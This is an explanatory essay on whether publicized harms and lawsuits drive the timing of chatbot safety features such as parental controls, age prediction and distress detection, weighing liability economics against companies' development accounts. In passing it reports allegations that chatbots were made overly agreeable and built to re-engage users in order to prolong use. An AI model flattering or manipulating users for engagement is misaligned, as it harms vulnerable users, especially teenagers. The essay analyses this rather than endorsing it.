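# Do Harm Incidents and Lawsuits Drive the Timing of Consumer AI Safety Features?

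## What is being dated: features, harms, lawsuits and the time between them

Consumer AI safety features, such as parental controls and age checks, are changes a company makes to a chatbot or similar product, its default settings or its rules to reduce harm to users or other people. Companies have often announced such features within weeks of a death, a news investigation or a lawsuit, and some of the lawyers who sue them believe little else would have led to the change. In *2024 Set To Be Crucial Year For Child Online Safety Litigation*, Miller (2023) quoted Matthew Bergman, whose firm brought the first product liability suits over young people's addiction to social media. Without regulation and civil suits, Bergman said, "these companies are not going to change their behavior." The companies say they do safety work anyway. When eight US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in October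 2026, the company replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

Much of this disagreement depends on which dates are compared, and people on both sides tend to pick the pair that suits them. So it helps to define what event each date marks before comparing any.

### Kinds of safety feature

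A by-default protection applies unless somebody changes it, so neither the teenager nor the parent has to turn it on. For example, in August 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

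A user tool does nothing until a user or a parent switches it on. *Legislation #FortheKids* (DeLorenzo, 2024) described both a user tool and a default at the video app TikTok. The "family pairing" controls, which let a parent manage a teenager's screen time and search settings, were optional, while teenagers' accounts were private by default. The difference matters for dating these features because a default protects users from the day of release, while a user tool protects a given child only after a parent finds it, which may never happen.

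Model behaviour rules are specific to AI products. The developer trains or instructs the model to respond in a certain way, for example to give a crisis line number when a user mentions suicide. These rules don't appear in the product's interface, and a company can change them without telling anyone, so outsiders often have to rely on the company to say when a rule took effect.

Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age, from checking an identity document to guessing from how somebody uses an account. Other protections depend on it, because a time limit for minors does not apply to a 14-year-old whose account gives an adult's age. Finally, a company can withdraw a product or one of its functions from everyone or a group of users. For users under 18, for instance, Meta's settlement bans image filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.

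Companies tend to announce different kinds of safety features together. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI mentioned "parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections". Parental controls are usually a user tool, while age-appropriate model protections are a set of rules for model behaviour. The two need not have arrived at the same time or protect the same children.

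### Eight dates

At least eight events in the history of a safety feature can carry a date, and news reports often merge several of them:

- **Product launch:** the day the public can first use the product.
- **First internal warning:** the day somebody inside the company first reports the danger.
- **Injury:** the harm itself, which may have no single day.
- **First publicity:** the first account in the press, at a hearing or in a court filing. From then on the injury is a publicized harm.
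- **Lawsuit:** the day the plaintiffs file.
- **Announcement:** the day the company promises the feature.
- **General release:** the day everyone for whom the company intends the feature has it.
- **Evidence that it works:** the day somebody publishes a test or data showing that the feature reduces the harm, or at least that a teenager cannot get round it in a minute.

A lag is the time between two stated dates, so a lag with only one stated end ("the company took two years") has no definite meaning.

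In an invented example, a company called Fernway runs Pip, a companion chatbot (one designed for ongoing personal conversation, often in the role of a character). Six months after launch, a Fernway employee writes a memo saying that many teenagers talk to Pip until three in the morning and that some of them seem to be getting worse. The employee proposes locking teenagers' accounts overnight, but Fernway doesn't act. The following year, a hospital admits a 15-year-old after weeks of talking to Pip instead of sleeping, a newspaper reports the case, and the family sues. Fernway then announces an overnight lock.

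| Event | Date | Measured from the first warning | Measured from the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product launch | 1 March 2023 | 6 months before | 23 months before |
| First internal warning | 1 September 2023 | 0 | 17 months before |
| Injury | 1 June 2024 | 9 months | 8 months before |
| First publicity | 1 November 2024 | 14 months | 3 months before |
| Lawsuit | 1 February 2025 | 17 months | 0 |
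| Announcement | 15 February 2025 | 17½ months | 2 weeks |
| General release | 1 June 2025 | 21 months | 4 months |
| Evidence that it works | 1 March 2026 | 30 months | 13 months |

Fernway's press office can say that the company acted within two weeks of the lawsuit, and the family's lawyer can say that teenagers waited 21 months for the same lock after an employee proposed it. Both statements are true. Proof that the lock works comes 30 months after the memo, and for the last nine of those months the feature is in use but nobody outside the company has tested it.

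Two of the eight dates are especially hard to work with in real cases. One is the first internal warning, which usually stays secret unless a leak or court case reveals it, so the public record of warnings leans towards companies that have been sued or exposed. Even when a warning is reported publicly, it may at first be only an allegation. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early "despite internal warnings", but a claim in a complaint does not establish whether or when anyone gave a warning.

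Lawsuits are also hard to date because they can last for years. A coalition of states sued Meta in October 2023, and the trial opened in August 2026. A federal judge then entered a consent judgment, which is a court-enforceable settlement, 34 months after the filing. The order gave Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). A present-tense headline about a feature can therefore appear half a year before the feature does.

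### Who sues, and on what grounds

Families sue over an injury or a death. In a wrongful death claim, relatives seek compensation for a death they say was the company's fault. In a defective design claim, the plaintiff argues that the product was unreasonably dangerous as built, even if it worked as intended. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users. Many families also claim negligence, arguing that the company took less care than it reasonably should have. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026. The suits allege negligence, and one concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

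Some families also rely on strict liability, under which a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. Strict liability traditionally applies to products, so lawyers put much effort into arguing over whether an app counts as a product. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, noted that Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 to extend the legal definition of "product" to most social media platforms.

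State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, mostly sue under different laws. Consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and a state using them can focus on the difference between what a company told the public about safety and what it knew. The eight suits of October 2026 rest on such laws, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it's hurting kids and lying* (2026). The states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would trust it and stay longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

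Public nuisance is an older idea that lets a government sue over conduct that burdens the whole community. Miller found that Massachusetts used it against Meta, pointing to the cost to its schools and health system. Hundreds of school districts have tried the same argument, starting with Seattle's in January 2023.

These differences matter for safety features because the plaintiffs can win different things. A family that wins mainly gets money. For example, in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026). The company may change its product to avoid another verdict, but the verdict does not require it to. A state can ask the court to order the change itself. When a feature appears in a consent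 judgment, its connection to the lawsuit is clear.

### Section 230 and the turn to product design

For most of the internet's history, cases like these rarely got far in the United States, mainly because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains that the law bars a claim if the defendant provides or uses an online service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from someone else. If a stranger posts something dangerous and a reader is harmed, the reader's claim against the website normally meets all three conditions and fails. Courts have dismissed defamation, negligence and cyberstalking claims on this basis.

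Congress passed Section 230 partly to encourage safety measures. Before 1996, some courts had ruled that a service that removed some offensive posts became liable for the ones it missed, so the safest course for a company was to remove nothing. Section 230 removed that liability. This history suggests that more liability does not always bring more protection. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that if the law were cut back, some companies might remove more harmful material, others might change nothing because they expect few lawsuits, and others might stop moderating altogether. Critics answer that the law has freed large technology companies from responsibility for their own design decisions, an argument that appears in a text from the California State Assembly.

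Plaintiffs have found a way around companies' legal protection by suing over product design instead of content that users post, such as a harmful video. These suits concern the company's own choices, such as sending notifications at midnight, offering endless scrolling or not checking users' ages. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described this as a shift in how plaintiffs frame their claims, with the law still strongly protecting companies from suits over users' posts.

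How well the new framing works remains unsettled. MultiState wrote in early 2026 that lower state courts had "almost universally" refused to apply Section 230 to social media addiction claims, but the trial judge in the main federal litigation found that many of the features at issue involve publishing other people's content, and that Section 230 therefore bars part of the case. Meta appealed, and in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) the Ninth Circuit did not decide who was right about design. It held only that Section 230 is "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", so a company that loses the argument early generally has to wait for a final judgment to appeal.

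This affects how much anyone can learn about dates, because a case that survives the first motions moves to discovery, in which the company must hand over documents and its employees must testify under oath. Memos like the one at Fernway come to light in discovery. EFF, a digital rights group, called the ruling absurd and argued that it contradicts the text and purpose of the law, because a shield that works only at the end of a long case leaves the company to bear the cost of litigation.

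Section 230, the 1996 law, fits chatbots poorly because it does not cover content that a company materially helps to create, and a chatbot's text comes from the company's own model, as American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* pointed out. The same article warned that whether the law covers chatbots is still an open question, since a chatbot's output also depends on the training data and on what the user typed. AI companies also have other defences. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow has had to argue that constitutional free speech protection does not cover the company's conduct.

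### Three questions and three explanations

The popular claim that harm drives safety features combines three questions. Did the feature come after a harm? Did the harm cause it? If a related event prompted it, was that event the injury, the news report, the lawsuit, a new law or a finding inside the company?

The dates show only that Fernway's lock came a year after the injury. Whether the injury caused it depends on what Fernway would have done otherwise, and a ninth date, the day the engineers started work, would help answer that. If they started in December 2024, the lawsuit cannot have prompted the work, though it may have hurried the announcement, and the newspaper story is a more likely cause. If they started in the spring of 2024, before the injury, the lock was neither a reactive protection, which a company introduces because of a harm that has already occurred, nor an anticipatory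 one, which arrives before any known harm of the kind it addresses.

There are three competing explanations for when companies actually released these features. The first is that publicized harms and lawsuits force companies to protect users sooner than they otherwise would. The second is that companies release features once their own development work and experience of real use have made the features ready, and a lawsuit shortly before a release is often a coincidence. The third is that companies time their features to meet, or get ahead of, deadlines set by new laws and regulators.

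## The view that publicized harm and lawsuits force companies to act

In October 2025 Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, had sued the company a year earlier over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She said the change came "about three years too late", according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*. Garcia doubted that the company had acted out of good citizenship, since in her view a good corporate citizen would not have released the chatbots to children. Her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, said the ban "never would have happened if Megan had not come forward".

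Other parents agree. Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025) reported that Mandi Furniss, a Texas mother who sued over chatbots' conversations with her autistic son, also thought the ban came too late. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent who testified as Jane Doe compared chatbot companies with other makers of consumer goods and wrote that they "should face consequences when their products harm the consuming public".

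### Why a company would wait

The parents' claim rests on incentives and doesn't require anyone at the company to wish children harm. A chatbot company gains when people use its product more. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a case for new legislation by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, with the stated aim to "improve re-engagement and ...". The eight states suing OpenAI make a similar accusation about ChatGPT's agreeableness.

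The worst harm falls on users and their families, and the company loses no money from it until someone makes it pay. But a company that bans minors loses those users, and one whose chatbot ends a long conversation at midnight loses the rest of that conversation. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, so the first company to protect its users may lose them to a less careful rival. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore delay protecting users until the harm becomes expensive for the company.

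The argument also depends on customers being unable to tell how dangerous each firm's product is, a premise its supporters rarely state. Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains why in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the field. If customers knew how risky each product was, they would pay less for the riskier ones, and firms would take the right amount of care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a careful firm can't charge more for being careful, and in Shavell's model it takes no care unless the law makes it liable.

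Chatbots seem closer to the second case. A parent can't easily test how a chatbot will talk to a lonely teenager after three months. Jane Doe had set parental controls on her son's devices and barred him from social media, but he used a chatbot anyway. The premise weakens after a widely reported death, though, because parents then learn about the danger. This is one way publicity could push a company to act even if nobody sued.

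### The economics of liability

A well-known test in American courts for when somebody should have taken a precaution comes from a shipping accident. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak and call the tugs that could have kept it afloat. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand used the algebra as an illustration and put no numbers into it. The court held that the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours.

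Suppose a chatbot company could spend $30 million (B) on a protection for minors that would eliminate a 10% chance (P) of $1 billion in harm (L). P times L is $100 million, which is more than B, so under the Hand test the company is negligent if it goes without the protection.

The test tells a court when to blame a company, but a company deciding in advance also asks how likely it is to pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this question into a formula. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimise

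x + p(x) × h

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The company, however, minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that somebody sues over the harm and y is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it has. The two formulas match only if a suit is certain and the company can afford the damages. Otherwise the company spends too little on care.

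If the company in the example has ample assets, its decision depends on q. Shavell assumes that every suit succeeds, so q here is the overall probability that the company must pay.

| Chance of having to pay | Expected payments the protection avoids | Cost of the protection | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $30 million | Wait |
| 30% | $30 million | $30 million | Either |
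| 50% | $50 million | $30 million | Protect |
| 100% | $100 million | $30 million | Protect |

If the company's lawyers put the chance of having to pay for the harm at 10%, the company saves $20 million by waiting, while its users face $100 million of expected harm. Then a first family sues, a judge lets the case go ahead, and the lawyers raise their estimate to 50%. The company now saves $20 million by acting, because its expected liability has risen, even though the product is just as dangerous as before.

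That first case gives the company a reason to add the protection because the company can use it to estimate what future injuries are likely to cost. The damages in the case itself don't provide that reason, since adding the protection won't change whether the company owes them.

Companies in Shavell's model also know q from the start and choose their level of care before any accident, so a credible threat of liability should lead them to add protections before harm occurs. Under this model, a lawsuit can prompt a new feature only if the company had misjudged its chance of having to pay or the courts changed that chance. Both are plausible for chatbots, since Section 230 had long kept that chance low for older online services and it was unclear whether judges would treat a chatbot as a product. The model predicts that features will arrive before the harm when the law is clear and companies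 understand the danger.

Several things keep q low, including the difficulty of proving causation and the cost of suing. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the loss, and Shavell points out that a company expecting to fall below that 50% threshold has no motive to reduce the risk. The threshold is hard to reach for a harm like a teenager's depression, which can have many causes. A suit can also cost more than it could recover. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim is certain to suffer $100 of harm unless the potential injurer takes care, $1 of care would cut the probability of harm to 1%, and a suit costs $200. Nobody sues, so the injurer takes no care and society loses $100. If victims did sue, the total expected cost would be only $4. This suggests that lawsuits should prompt protections against deaths and severe injuries much more than protections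 against small, widespread harms such as lost sleep.

The type of legal claim may also affect which kind of safety feature a company adds. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it has little reason to reduce the number of teenagers using its product. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too, so keeping teenagers out may be cheaper.

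### How a lawsuit reaches the company

Damages are the most direct way lawsuits put pressure on companies, though single awards are small for the largest ones. Half of the $6 million Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google was punitive damages, according to the child-safety group Shared Hope, and thousands of similar suits are pending. A state can win more in a single case. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law.

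Punitive damages can also make up for a low chance of being sued. Shavell shows that if only a fraction q of victims collect, multiplying damages by 1/q restores the full incentive to prevent harm. The Los Angeles jury doubled the basic award, which would be enough if half of all such victims won, but the award would have to be ten times the harm if only one in ten did.

A memo that one family obtains in discovery can help the next family prove what the company knew, which raises the company's expected liability for every similar injury. Garcia's case had reached discovery by the time Character.AI announced its ban. The company may have wanted to change the product before its documents came out, but the timing alone can't show that this was its motive.

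Publicity starts earlier, because journalists can report a complaint on the day the family files it. It also reaches lawmakers. Tech Policy Press partly attributed new Senate bills, including one that would bar minors from companion platforms, to the growing record of chatbot suits. Garcia and Jane Doe testified to senators in September 2025, the month before the ban.

Regulators' involvement makes it harder to tell what the lawsuits achieved by themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI said its decision was at least partly a response to regulators' inquiries. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven companies at the time. The families' supporters can argue that the suits and the publicity prompted the inquiries. If so, the suits deserve some of the credit, but the inquiries might have happened anyway.

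Investors and insurers can press a company before any verdict. An insurer that can observe precautions will charge careless companies more, so companies still have a reason to be careful even though the insurer pays the damages. Shavell says an insurer that can't observe precautions will generally sell only partial cover, which leaves the company with some of the risk. Potential acquirers also care about lawsuits. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, relays a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire the startup's technology without its legal problems. Character.AI filed in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

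A court order can dictate what a company changes, but otherwise the company chooses its own response, and the cheapest way to reduce expected payments may not be the best way to reduce harm. The parents' side quickly objected to Character.AI's response. Garcia called its plan for checking ages "meaningless without transparency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents her, said the changes did not address the design features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent.

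### Rule 407: repairs after an accident

A company might worry that adding a protection in response to a lawsuit will be taken as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this risk in US federal courts. When a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff may not use that measure to prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. In a 1961 case against Boeing, an appeals court allowed evidence of a later design change to an aircraft part because it showed that a safer design was possible.

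Garcia therefore could not use the ban to prove that the earlier product was defective, but she could cite it if Character.AI argued that it had no practical way to keep minors out. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury, so a teenager hurt after the ban took effect could use it as evidence.

The drafting committee's notes to *Rule 407* (2010) give two reasons for the rule, one of which is that a repair doesn't prove earlier fault. The committee quoted an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. In *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, Chao and Santos (2019) mention the related justification that the rule keeps hindsight bias from swaying jurors. Historians of safety features need the same caution. A protection that appears a month after a death shows that the company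 could build it by then, but not that the company had recognised the danger earlier.

The committee found its other reason "more impressive", which was that the law should encourage people to make things safer, or at least not discourage them. This assumes that companies consider how a repair could be used as evidence, and that some would leave a danger in place to avoid helping a plaintiff. It may overstate how much companies fear this. A company that has had one accident already has a strong reason to act, because the next victim can use the first accident to show that the company knew of the danger. In the worked example, acting saves the company $20 million once the chance of having to pay reaches 50%. Without Rule 407, it would still act unless the repair raised its expected payments in pending cases by more than $20 million.

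### When companies avoid looking, or cannot pay

Lawsuits can discourage companies from studying the harm their products cause. In the Fernway example, the employee's memo about teenagers talking to Pip until three in the morning would be the family's best evidence. A company whose employees never studied late-night use would have no such memo to hand over. Rule 407 helps only a little because it protects repairs, such as a new fence or warning label, but generally not the studies and reviews that follow an accident, according to the legal text *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. Consumer protection suits may discourage research most, since they often depend on what the company knew.

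The law can discourage companies from avoiding research into their products' risks if it gives them no advantage for ignorance, as with failure-to-warn claims and strict liability. Shavell points out that excusing companies for accidents nobody could foresee gives them less reason to learn about risks. Outsiders can hardly tell how often companies avoid this research, because a study that is never commissioned leaves no record. Lawsuits may well speed up protections against known dangers while slowing the discovery of new ones.

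Inability to pay is a more serious problem for the incentive argument, because a higher chance of being sued may not solve it. Suppose the company in the worked example has only $200 million in assets. It still has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, but it can lose at most $200 million. Even if that harm were certain to lead to a successful suit, the company's expected loss would be $20 million, less than the $30 million cost of the protection, so it would not act. Larger punitive damages wouldn't change this, because the company couldn't pay the original damages.

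A company that is sued may have little money to pay claims. Character.AI, for example, entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company told the court that high development costs had led to its bankruptcy, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. Families with claims must now compete with other creditors. Attorneys general have also weighed in, according to *After Disney Makes Bid for Character.ai, Attorneys General Weigh In on Bankruptcy* (2026).

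Lawmakers could require companies to carry liability insurance, with premiums that would reflect the full expected harm as long as insurers could judge the companies' precautions. They could also set safety standards that apply before anyone gets hurt. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

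His 1983 paper includes a numerical example in which firms could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability did better than a uniform safety standard, and using both did better still. When they had $60,000 and a 50% chance, the standard did better than liability, and adding liability to it brought no improvement. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants chatbots to be subject to both a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to minors, with published safety evaluations, and lawsuits when that fails.

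## The view that companies' own development and learning set the timing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and a week later the company announced details of new parental controls for ChatGPT, as Davies (2025) reported. OpenAI had described some of its safety work before the family sued, though the suit looks like the obvious cause. On 4 August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, said it was developing tools to detect distress, and mentioned work with over 90 physicians. After the suit, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said it had begun building family controls "earlier this year".

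Other companies give similar accounts. When more of the states' allegations against Meta became public in 2023, Meta replied that it had spent "a decade working on these issues" and that it offered over 30 tools for teenagers and parents, according to JURIST's *NYT and WSJ*. In October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued, Character.AI said it had invested heavily in trust and safety over the previous six months, according to Anderson's (2024) *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*.

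OpenAI also disputes the claim that it profits from keeping people in conversation. It argued in August 2025 that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, and that users who get real help will subscribe for longer. A subscription business has less to lose from a break reminder than one whose advertising revenue depends on time spent. But OpenAI also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, so it still has a reason to encourage habitual use. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

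In court, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025). If so, one protection was working, at least in part, before anyone sued. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. On the day of the suit, it also conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that this training can weaken over a long conversation.

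### What a company learns after release

Iterative deployment means releasing a system in stages and improving its safeguards based on what the developer learns from real use. Supporters argue that nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose chatbot. People use the same product to understand lab results, rehearse a talk with their boss, and seek help in a crisis.

Some of these situations are too rare to appear in a small trial. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A one-week trial with 1,000 typical users would include one or two such people. The same share of the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February 2026 would be about 1.35 million people.

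The problems OpenAI finds determine which fixes it builds. It found that some harmful content got through because a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, had underestimated its severity. The remedy was to adjust the threshold at which the classifier blocks a response. Other problems require a new rule for how the model behaves. OpenAI gave the example of a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might encourage the belief by responding with curiosity, so OpenAI planned to train it to explain the danger and recommend rest. For very long sessions, the company added the break reminder to the product itself.

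Warning signs can also be spread across separate conversations, so a later request looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the update improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

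This explains why a company needs real use to learn how common a problem is, but it explains less well why a company would fail to test for the problem at all. OpenAI deliberately writes difficult conversations for its tests, and by February 2026 it had methods for simulating long ones. It could have tried a simulated month of conversation with a distressed teenager before release, once somebody thought of it. Yet OpenAI did not say it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025. Learning from use also means that some people encounter the failure before the safeguard exists, which matters more the worse the harm is.

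### How long distress detection takes to build

The developer must first define distress. OpenAI writes guides that describe the signs of conditions such as mania or suicidal intent, and what a good or bad reply looks like. People then use the guides to label example conversations, which the developer needs for training and testing. Even clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when they rated whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable.

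Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because messages that suggest suicide risk are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 450 messages correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so only about one alert in 23 will be right. For half the alerts to be right, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.045% without missing more real cases.

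How accurate a detector must be depends on what it triggers. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. A mistaken message to a parent could damage a teenager's trust, and if most messages are mistaken, parents may start to ignore them. The same detector could therefore be accurate enough to show helpline numbers months before it is accurate enough to message parents.

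The developer also has to improve how the chatbot responds once it recognises distress. OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5, whose label suggests a date of 3 October 2025, with the version released on 15 August. In deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of responses that met the company's standards rose from 77% to 91%. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 versions are seven weeks apart, but the work with physicians had begun before August.

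Some features need staff to run them. Trusted Contact lets an adult user name someone for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. The contact must first accept the role, and trained reviewers check every alert before it goes out, aiming to do so within an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI first mentioned the idea on the day the Raine suit was filed and began releasing the feature 254 days later.

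OpenAI began releasing age prediction 126 days after announcing it. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age and the hours when the person is active. OpenAI had warned in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that this "isn't easy to get right". When the release began, the company said in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that deployment would help it learn which signals improve accuracy. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age with a selfie, and some soon complained about having to, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. The more dangerous error is classing minors as adults, which the system had done about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Sherwood News.

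Some safety features take less time to develop. OpenAI's list of parental controls on 2 September 2025 didn't include blackout hours, when a teenager can't use ChatGPT. Two weeks later, OpenAI called them "a new control we're adding" and promised them by the end of the month. A setting that doesn't have to detect anything can evidently be ready in weeks, so long development times are a weaker excuse when a time limit arrives late than when a detection system does.

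### Causing a feature and hastening its announcement

The break reminders are good evidence for the companies' view. OpenAI released them 22 days before the Raine suit, so that suit could not have caused them, and no other lawsuit is known to have prompted them. But they came after Raine's death and about ten months after Garcia sued Character.AI, so earlier publicity about chatbots may have had some influence.

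Similarly, Character.AI promised a separate model for teenagers in the autumn of 2024, before families in Texas sued that December. But the promise came after Garcia's suit and several Futurism stories about dangerous characters on the service. A company that faces repeated suits and investigations can nearly always show that its work on a safety feature began before the latest one.

A company's schedule can also depend on plans that have little to do with safety. OpenAI planned an adult mode for ChatGPT that would allow some content it had previously restricted, which made checking ages "a necessary first step", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. This supports the view that product plans set the timing, though OpenAI's own account is more flattering. It also shows the limits of consulting experts. Sherwood News, citing The Wall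 Street Journal, said OpenAI's mental health council unanimously opposed the adult mode after learning of the decision in January. OpenAI later delayed the mode, saying it wanted to focus on other products.

An incident causes a feature if the company would not otherwise have built it. It hastens the feature if the company would have released it anyway, but later. It can also bring forward the announcement without changing the release date. OpenAI acknowledged this last effect on 26 August 2025, when it said that it had planned to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, noted that OpenAI had already said it was working on parental controls and that the new element in September was a clear timeline.

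Announcing a feature early makes the wait for it look longer. OpenAI was only "exploring" trusted contacts when it first mentioned them, so part of the 254-day lag reflects how early that mention came. If the company had first mentioned the feature in February 2026, when it said it would come "soon", the same work would have appeared to take ten weeks.

Releasing a safety feature sooner can matter a great deal even if the company would have built it eventually. If the Raine suit brought better distress detection forward by two months, it probably helped users who were in crisis during those months. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was "making a focused effort" to launch as many improvements as possible that year, which suggests that the suit may have affected the releases as well as the announcement.

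### Checking whether work was under way

A company can say that work is "under way" when it has a full team and a release date, or when one employee has a proposal. Outsiders can't tell which, and publicity may determine whether the proposal ever gets a team. OpenAI said on 2 September 2025 that more than 90 physicians had contributed to its research on mental health conversations. By 27 October it was citing more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI may have planned this growth, but one would also expect it if the suit had led the company to put more resources into the project.

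The trial of the states' case against Meta produced much better evidence about one feature, Instagram's "Take a Break" reminder. Instagram launched it as an optional tool in December 2021 and made it the default for teenagers in September 2024. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described this as learning from experience. Few teenagers turned the reminder on, so Instagram sent notifications encouraging them to. When that helped less than the company had hoped, it changed the default, according to Gizmodo's *At Trial, Instagram Head Denies Having ‘Stalled’ Teen ‘Take a Break’ Feature*. An internal document showed that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used the reminder, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). A lawyer for the states pointed out that the new default came after their 2023 lawsuit.

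George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified that the team had argued for making the reminder automatic for younger teenagers. The proposal wasn't approved because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", with "core metrics" meaning how long and how often people used the product, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*. Instagram's director of product design also acknowledged that the company knew fewer people would use the reminder if it wasn't the default, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Mosseri denied stalling. But if Volichenko is right, Instagram's own staff had proposed the automatic reminder by 2023 at the latest, and further learning can't explain the delay after that. His testimony also doesn't show that the states' lawsuit led the company to change its decision.

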